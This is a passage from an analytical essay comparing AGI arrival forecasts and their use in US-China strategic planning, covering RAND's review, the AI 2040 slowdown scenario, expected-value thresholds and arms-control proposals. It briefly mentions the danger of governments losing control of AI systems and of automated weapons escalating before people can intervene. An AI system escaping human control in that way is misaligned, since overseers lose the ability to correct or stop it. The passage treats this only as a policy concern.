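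Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND, unlike the earlier study, is about the date of AGI. It gives 2047 as the median date for HLMI in the most recent large survey of experts. That survey was still the latest available when the review appeared in early 2026, because AI Impacts did not publish the 2042 date from its next round until September. But the respondents had given their answers more than two years before the review appeared.

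Strategic forecasts also report that estimates from other methods have moved earlier. The Metaculus median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compares computing power with that of the brain, gave a median of around 2050. Analysts who put newer trends into models of this kind now get central estimates of around 2030 rather than 2040.

The review gives 2040 as a predicted date once. Sarma and colleagues cite a European policy assessment that found AGI could plausibly emerge "between 2030 and 2040 or earlier". Here 2040 is the late end of a range, and they report no probability for it. The assessment adds little confirmation because it reviewed the same evidence and RAND published both documents, although Sarma and colleagues call it independent and count it as a sign that the methods agree.

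The review sorts experts into three schools of opinion:

- "Scaling maximalists" think that larger versions of current systems, with AI's help in research, will reach AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the main example.
- "Paradigm shift advocates" think that current methods need important additions. Some expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and others in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, belongs here because he argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan.
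- "Economic skeptics" expect AI to transform the economy in the 2040s or later, because companies, regulators and workers will be slow to adapt. They may hold any view about when AGI itself arrives.

These schools differ in which event they forecast as well as when they expect it. Paradigm shift advocates could give 2040 as the date for a new kind of machine, while economic skeptics could give the same year for a changed economy.

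The review is least reliable on the definition of HLMI. Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap between HLMI and the full automation of labor (FAOL) in the 2023 survey to show that wording affects survey answers. But there they define HLMI as the 2012–13 poll did, as machines that can match an ordinary person in most lines of work. The 2023 respondents had estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Elsewhere, Sarma and colleagues describe this standard more accurately.

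The mistake matters because Sarma and colleagues cite the gap as showing an effect of wording. If HLMI meant matching a typical worker in most professions, it would be no surprise that automating every occupation took much longer. The gap would then reflect the difference between two achievements rather than an effect of wording.

Reading 2047 as the date when machines will match typical workers makes researchers look more cautious than they were. They gave that date for something considerably harder, so they presumably expected machines to match typical workers sooner. A planner who misreads the date this way might start preparing years too late.

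Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and Sarma and colleagues say that among the errors they had to correct were places where the draft merged distinct concepts. The wrong definition may have got in that way. A person could easily make the same mistake, because both surveys use the same name for their milestone.

### *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project calls the main plan in *AI 2040* "Plan A" and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments jointly delay it until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, repeated in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the plan is not a forecast.

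Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", under which companies in several countries would develop their systems slowly and safely. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios that development would then take perhaps a decade instead of a year. The extra time is meant to reduce the danger of losing control of AI, give governments a chance to work out policies, and soften job losses.

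The date in *AI 2040* matches the one from the 2012–13 poll, but neither supports the other because they refer to different events under different assumptions. Poll respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive if nothing seriously disrupted science. *AI 2040* gives a date for superintelligence, which arrives that late only because governments deliberately hold back AI development.

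In the scenario, AI transforms the economy before 2040, and long before superintelligence exists. A reader's comment on the announcement quotes a footnote in which world economic output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, even under the agreed limits. (The footnote has "200x orders of magnitude", which the reader rightly suspected was a slip.) That is growth of about 70 percent a year for ten years.

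Another commenter questions the scenario's assumption that by 2028 political leaders will have accepted that there is a race to superintelligence and that any response must involve China. The commenter also thinks the scenario neglects the possibility that the US government would take over the AI companies. These are serious objections to the plan's chances of success, but the AI Futures Project doesn't present the plan as a forecast. It claims only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

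### If the date moved by fifteen years

The newest survey estimate for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 2042. Moving that date to 2027 or 2057 shows how much each argument depends on it.

*Global Trends 2040* would need little revision if the later date were right, because none of its arguments needs human-level AI before 2040. The earlier date would weaken it much more. The Council expects people and machines to work in teams in many future jobs, and recommends that countries retrain their workers. Both ideas assume that people will still have plenty of work that machines can't do better and more cheaply. If HLMI existed from 2027, that assumption could fail well before 2040, and the five scenarios would leave out the largest change of the period. The Council gives no date for AGI, but its report still depends on AGI not arriving early.

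Geist and Lohn's study has the same weakness, which they acknowledge. If HLMI came in 2027, superintelligence might follow before 2040, a case they set aside. If HLMI came in 2057, their point about missile launchers would still hold, since AI can frighten a rival without reaching human level.

A delay in the narrower capabilities they discuss would matter more. Their workshop participants agreed that the greatest danger comes just after AI makes something new possible, before people understand its faults. A delay would make that period begin later. But participants in the first workshop also assumed that future weapons would resemble those in development in 2017, because armed forces replace equipment slowly. That assumption was reasonable for 2040 but would be doubtful for 2055.

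It is impossible to tell how many answers in the Elon canvass would change, because Rainie and Anderson did not ask what kind of AI each participant expected by 2040. Sarma and colleagues' review would change little, because its three schools already cover both dates and they advise planners to prepare for a range of futures instead of a single year.

*AI 2040* depends most heavily on a date, 2030, when superintelligence would arrive unless the United States and China agreed to hold it back until 2040. If that date moved to 2045, the agreement would delay nothing. The two countries might still want one, but they would have many more years to negotiate it. If the date moved to 2028, they would probably have too little time to negotiate and verify a slowdown.

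The date can also change what people recommend. Sarma and colleagues describe wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. An official who mistakes the horizon of *Global Trends 2040* for an AGI forecast would enter such an exercise believing that the intelligence agencies expected AGI to be about fourteen years away.

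## Planning for great-power competition when the date is uncertain

A government can use the 2023 AI Impacts survey to justify either taking or rejecting the same precaution. Respondents asked about tasks gave machines about a 37 percent chance of surpassing people by 2040, while those asked about occupations gave about 12 percent. A precaution worth taking only if the chance is above 20 percent would therefore be justified under the first estimate but not the second. Because of this problem, researchers at RAND and elsewhere have looked for policies that make sense whichever date is right. Strategists also disagree about how much it matters which country builds AGI first.

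### How a date becomes a deadline

Governments need to know the date early because their preparations are slow. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, announced its first plant in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015.

Agreements between states take years too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes this point about arms control in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

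The latest year to start a programme is the forecast date minus the lead time. Suppose a government wants to finish a ten-year programme before the chance of machines surpassing people reaches 20 percent. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2023 results, that chance is reached in 2031 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and in 2051 for the full automation of labor (FAOL). The government should therefore have started by 2021 if it plans around HLMI, but can wait until 2041 if it plans around FAOL. A three-year programme would have to start by 2028 or 2048, so the government could watch developments a little longer before choosing.

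The date also affects which country is ahead when AGI arrives. Brundage notes that American companies and their partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands produce most of the advanced chips, but that China may make a larger share over time. An early date therefore favours the United States by leaving China less time to build its own supply. He doubts that any American lead would be large, because the leading companies can't yet stop skilled government hackers from stealing their systems.

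A state that expects to lose the race may be tempted to attack before its rival wins. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, calls this a preventive attack. The targets could be laboratories, chip plants, data centres, power supplies or the researchers themselves. In simplified form, the attacker expects to gain if

s × B > C,

where *s* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *B* is the benefit of stopping the rival, and *C* is the cost, including any retaliation. If the benefit is a hundred times the cost, the attacker breaks even with a 1 percent chance of success. Mueller warns that some attacks on AI would be very cheap, so even poor odds might not discourage them.

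He describes three ways to deter such attacks, and each changes one part of the inequality:

- Protection lowers *s*. A country can hide or harden its data centres and keep backups, but it has to pay in advance, and an attacker can choose whatever weak point remains.
- Threats of retaliation raise *C*. They work poorly against sabotage or hacking if the victim can't prove who was responsible.
- Reassurance lowers *B*. A country that shares technology, or shows its rival what it is doing, gives the rival less to gain from an attack.

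Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks armed forces and economies would need more than a few years after that to use it widely. But he argues that leaders' beliefs about the date matter more than the date itself. An official who mistakes a median forecast for a deadline, as Live Science did, could therefore make an attack more likely even if the technology had not changed.

### Whether racing is dangerous, and whether winning matters

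The contributors to the collection start from very different dates.

| Author | When AGI arrives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Kreps | 15 to 30 years after 2025 | Rivals misjudge each other during a long period of uncertainty |
| Miles Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work done on a computer | Companies and countries neglect safety in order to win |
| Karl Mueller | Not before the 2030s | One state attacks another's AI industry |
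| James Fearon | His argument does not depend on a date | Small groups gain access to weapons of mass destruction |

Kreps, a political scientist, argues that a fast race could be safer than a slow one. She compares the years before AGI with the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises, including Berlin and Cuba. AI progress is harder to observe than missiles because much of it is hidden in code and data. If AGI came sooner, the uncertain years before it would be fewer. AGI might also help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

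Kreps's conclusion depends on the date she assumes for AGI. Hurrying could remove many dangerous years if AGI is decades away, but very few if Brundage is right about 2027. Kreps also assumes that governments can roughly judge their rivals' progress, for instance from published test results and the size of computing clusters. She concedes that a country may lose out if it reveals its progress while its rival hides its own. A faster race would probably make that problem worse.

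Brundage thinks competition is already making companies careless. He writes that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides respond to each other before any person can stop them. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

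His short-range forecasts are less convincing than his account of the incentives. He predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics. The benchmark scores that Epoch AI collected for that date are impressive, but they do not show that this happened. Competition could still lead companies to cut corners if AGI were twenty years away, so that part of his argument holds even if his dates are wrong.

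Fearon, also a political scientist, doubts that reaching AGI first would let one great power conquer another. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. AGI would change this only if it made possible a strike that destroyed every enemy nuclear weapon or an almost perfect defence.

A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to succeed together, and nobody could rehearse it. The defender could add decoys and move or hide its weapons. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, since an enemy could smuggle a bomb into a port. Fearon draws on later work by Edward Geist, co-author of RAND's 2018 study of AI and nuclear war, who argues that combining all the sensor data for such a strike may be impossible for any computer.

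If Fearon is right, it matters much less whether the United States or China gets there first. But his argument is stronger for a nuclear power's homeland than for disputed territory. He accepts that better targeting could help China attack Taiwan, and that the defenders might then need time to adapt. A first strike would probably fail, but a frightened leader who believes it would work might still order one. Fearon thinks a planned strike is unlikely, and sees more danger in a severe crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

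### Invention or adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a different reason not to treat being first as decisive. He argues that a technology changes the balance of power when a country uses it throughout its economy, and that the country that invents it may not be the one that does this best. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss his 2024 book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and Ding replies to them.

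His theory applies to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in most industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemical inventions, but the United States gained more from spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes across its factories. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster through the American economy, and American productivity rose sharply in the 1990s.

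Ding explains the difference mainly by the number of people trained to apply a technology. In Britain's industrial revolution, these people learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes, and in the computer age they took computer science degrees. He thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to train people to use AI across its economy. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports his finding that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts imply.

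If AI spread from 2040 as slowly as electricity did in American factories, the main shift in power would come between 2060 and 2080, and a lead of a year or two at the start would hardly matter. A preventive attack would also achieve less, because destroying a rival's laboratory would not stop the rival from adopting the technology later. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then try to use their discoveries better than they do. In that case, China would have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to bomb them.

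David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because its population was too small, which would make it a poor test of Ding's theory. Ding answers that Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now at about 65 percent. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can tell in advance which inventions will prove general-purpose. He adds that if shifts in power take decades, few politicians have any incentive to act in time.

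Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the most serious difficulty for applying the theory to HLMI. They ask whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers, so that its ability to copy itself would drive its adoption. Ding's mechanism depends on large numbers of trained people, but HLMI could install AI systems and reorganise companies around them, so the old delay of several decades might not apply.

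Some delay would remain because, as Fearon points out, even a brilliant weapon design needs factories and thousands of decisions by people whose interests conflict. Ding's argument is probably strongest for the years before HLMI, when countries still depend on people to put AI to use. That is also when education and training policy can have an effect.

### One decision and two survey questions

Suppose a government expects to lose $100 billion if machines surpass people by 2040 and it has not prepared. A $20 billion precaution would avert the whole loss. If *p* is the chance of arrival by 2040, *L* the loss and *C* the cost, the precaution pays when

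p × L > C, or p > C/L = 20 percent.

Straight lines between known points on the 2023 curves give a fair approximation of the chances by 2040, which were not published. The chance of HLMI reaches 20 percent in 2031 and 50 percent in 2047, which gives about 37 percent by 2040 (20 + 30 × 9/16). The chance of FAOL reaches 10 percent in 2037 and, in Adamczewski's recalculation, 20 percent in 2051, which gives about 12 percent by 2040 (10 + 10 × 3/14).

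| Question | Chance by 2040 | Expected loss averted | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 37% | $37 billion | $20 billion | Gain of $17 billion |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 12% | $12 billion | $20 billion | Loss of $8 billion |

Whether the government should pay depends on how the two questions are combined. The mean of 37 and 12 percent is about 25 percent, so by that method it should pay. But Adamczewski's pooled curve, which uses medians, does not reach 20 percent until 2048, so by that method it should not. Adamczewski has very little confidence in the choice of method.

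The example leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions could reverse the advice:

- The precaution might not work fully. If it averted only half of the loss, the chance would have to exceed 40 percent, and neither question would justify it.
- Some of the spending might be useful anyway. If half of it kept its value when no such machines arrived, the threshold would fall to about 11 percent, and both questions would justify it.
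- Earlier arrival might do more damage. If the loss were $200 billion for machines that arrived by 2037, the expected loss on the FAOL curve would be about $22 billion (0.10 × 200 + 0.02 × 100), just enough to justify the cost.
- A war or other disaster might delay AI, a possibility that the HLMI figure leaves out. The chance of HLMI falls from 37 to 20 percent if disruption would prevent it in about 46 percent of the cases in which it would otherwise have arrived.

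The calculation also treats the decision as a single choice, although a government might be able to wait and learn more. It assumes that the government can't affect the date and cares only about the average result, but governments often pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as people do when they buy insurance.

### RAND's advice for either date

Sarma and colleagues try to give advice that officials can use without choosing between such numbers. They begin with the common argument that governments should plan around early dates because preparing too late does more harm than preparing too soon. If AI transformed the world in the early 2030s, an unprepared government might face dangerous systems without safeguards. If the change came only in 2050, a government that had prepared in the 2020s would still have useful resources, such as laboratories for testing AI and staff who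 understood it.

They also give reasons not to rely on this argument. Money spent on an uncertain future is not available for present problems. Hasty regulation can favour large companies, which can afford to comply, and can hold back defensive uses of AI. Officials easily overlook these drawbacks because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

If the possible loss were large enough, this argument would justify almost any precaution. In the worked example, raising *L* lowers the threshold *C/L*. If the loss were a thousand times the cost, a 0.1 percent chance would be enough to justify the precaution. A planner therefore also needs evidence that the precaution would reduce the loss. Sarma and colleagues similarly want forecasters to estimate how the outcome would change under different policies.

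Their advice for the main areas of policy depends on the date to different degrees.

| Policy | When to act | How the date matters |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise, testing, monitoring and international forums | Now | Useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050 |
| Research, computing infrastructure and training | Continuously | Stopping and restarting wastes long investments |
| Protection against dangerous uses | When a system shows the ability, even before its release | Assume the earlier plausible dates |
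| Help for displaced workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Build the system years in advance |
| Strict safety rules in the near term | If AI is likely to become dangerous soon | Makes sense only for early dates |

The advice about workers also requires planning ahead, even though it is meant to respond to observed events. A government can wait for unemployment to rise before it pays larger benefits, but it may need years to pass the laws and set up retraining. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that sudden automation might leave few new jobs to retrain for.

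For longer forecasts, they recommend deciding in advance what evidence would prompt a reassessment. Examples are an AI system that completes, without help, software projects lasting several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second would be hard to judge. AI already writes most of the new code at Anthropic, so one official could claim the threshold had passed, while another could reply that coding is only part of research.

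Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such thresholds as trip wires that set off an automatic response. They note that AI has passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and that no single achievement changed policy dramatically. This is a good reason not to fix the response in advance, but also a reason to doubt that a threshold would have any effect if it did not oblige anyone to act. A government could bind itself to hold a review by a certain deadline and leave the result open.

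Some officials have already practised planning without an agreed date. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, began classified exercises on the possible arrival of AGI. He told TIME that officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves under different circumstances.

### Danzig's case for planning without prediction

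Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made a more general argument in *Driving in the Dark* (2011), a paper on prediction and national security. He wrote that defence planners can't avoid making long-range predictions but should expect many of them to be wrong. Preparing for several scenarios helps, though events may match none of them. He therefore advised planners to rely less on prediction by shortening the time between a decision and its result, postponing choices that can wait, buying adaptable equipment, building more for short-term use, and keeping different approaches in competition.

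His advice fits the lead-time calculation. Shortening a programme from ten years to three moves its latest starting date on the HLMI curve from 2021 to 2028, without any improvement in the forecast. The extra seven years are valuable when forecasters disagree by decades and have no prospect of agreeing soon.

A chip plant still takes years to build, however, and adaptable equipment usually costs more or does each job less well. Danzig's approach also depends on having time to react once the situation becomes clear. If an intelligence explosion packed years of progress into a few months, even a three-year programme would be too slow unless it had already begun.

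### Objections to planning around survey dates

One objection is that averages hide the early dates, which may matter most to a planner. For example, among respondents asked how likely full automation of labor (FAOL) was within 20 years, the median answer was 2 percent, but the mean was 12 percent. Most thought it very unlikely, while about one in seven gave it a chance of 30 percent or more.

A planner who looks only at the median would miss that minority, which the mean includes. This objection to the median is strongest for FAOL, where the published 50 percent date is 79 years later than the 10 percent date. Planners should ask for the early part of the curve as well as its middle.

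Another objection is that preparing for early dates could start or speed up a race. Kreps describes the general problem, known in international relations as the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures can look threatening to another, which responds with its own. Officials in Washington may think RAND's advice to invest continuously in American AI applies whatever the date, but officials in Beijing could see it as an attempt to win the race.

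In a war game that TIME attended in Paris, the players representing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, who had surveyed AI researchers in 2018, told them that they had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Nobody spent any resources on AI safety that turn. The game's designers believe that powerful AI is near and probably dangerous, and they built the rules on those beliefs. The game is therefore weak evidence of what would really happen, but better evidence of how quickly people start to race once they accept those assumptions.

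Governments can also race without believing in an early date. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist cited it as evidence of a shrinking American lead and argued for less regulation. The White House's AI plan, released that July, did not mention AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on it, told TIME that most people in the administration thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was overblown. Keeping early forecasts quiet would therefore not have prevented this competition. Governments would do better to choose preparations that alarm a rival less, such as testing AI systems or protecting them from theft.

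A third difficulty is that forecasts can change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It became a target for the whole industry, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI will arrive early may similarly attract money and talent, and so bring AGI closer. It may also frighten governments into slowing development.

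Nobody has measured the size of either effect for AGI, but both make it harder to judge forecasters. If a warning about AGI in 2030 persuaded governments to delay it, the absence of AGI in 2030 would not show that the warning had been wrong.

### Agreements between the United States and China

An agreement could reduce the danger from a race, but negotiators would need to begin before they knew the date. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. Brundage wants governments to agree on some basic standards without waiting for a crisis over AI. He argues that neither the United States nor China would gain if the other lost control of its AI or let terrorists steal it.

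He cites one early step, the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The principle makes sense whether AGI is two years away or thirty, because it concerns who has the authority to use a weapon, not how capable AI is.

Limits on AI development would be much harder to check. Inspectors can look for large data centres, and the most advanced chips come from a few manufacturers. But inspectors can't tell from outside what a data centre is computing, and they can't always tell who controls it. Brundage thinks special hardware could confirm some facts about an AI system without revealing its secrets, though the methods need more research.

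Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, expect a traditional treaty to fail because civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would have to examine each country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. The cartel would not stop the race, but it could help each government see what the other was building.
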